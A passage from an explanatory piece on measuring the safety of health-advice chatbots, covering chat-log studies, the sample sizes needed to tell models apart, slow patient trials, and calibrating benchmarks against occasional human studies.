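Logs of ordinary chatbot use are a cheaper source of evidence. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) identified 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South and scored the safety of the replies. Logs record what people actually ask, which can reveal that a benchmark's prompts are too tidy, but they don't usually record whether the person went to hospital.

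### Why developers can't do this for every release

The number of people needed rises steeply as the difference between models shrinks. Suppose that users of one model make the right decision with probability p₁ and users of another with probability p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

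A test needs about 370 people per model, with one case each, to distinguish 35% from 45%, and about 9,000 to distinguish 35% from 37%. Many of the gaps between leading models on HealthBench are only about two percentage points, and a program can measure them overnight.

Studies with patients are slower still. Brodeur and colleagues needed seven months to complete 100 chats, at a clinic that scheduled 1,452 urgent visits in that time. Recruitment was so slow that they raised the payment from $25 to $50. Every chat also took up a physician's time. Halfway through, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays, so even this small study tested two models. The study's results appeared in *The Lancet* about 18 months after it began.

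In remarks quoted by mivision (2026), Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, compares such tests to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison fits the risk, but a medicine stays the same after its trial and a model may not. For example, one of the models Hua and colleagues tested was OpenAI's "chat-latest," a name that can refer to a different model a few weeks later.

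A more practical plan is to run a large human study occasionally and, between studies, rely on a benchmark whose scores matched the study's results. This works only while new models behave much like those in the study. If a new chatbot asks three short questions before giving advice, for example, people may respond to it differently, and the benchmark will need to be checked against a new human study.
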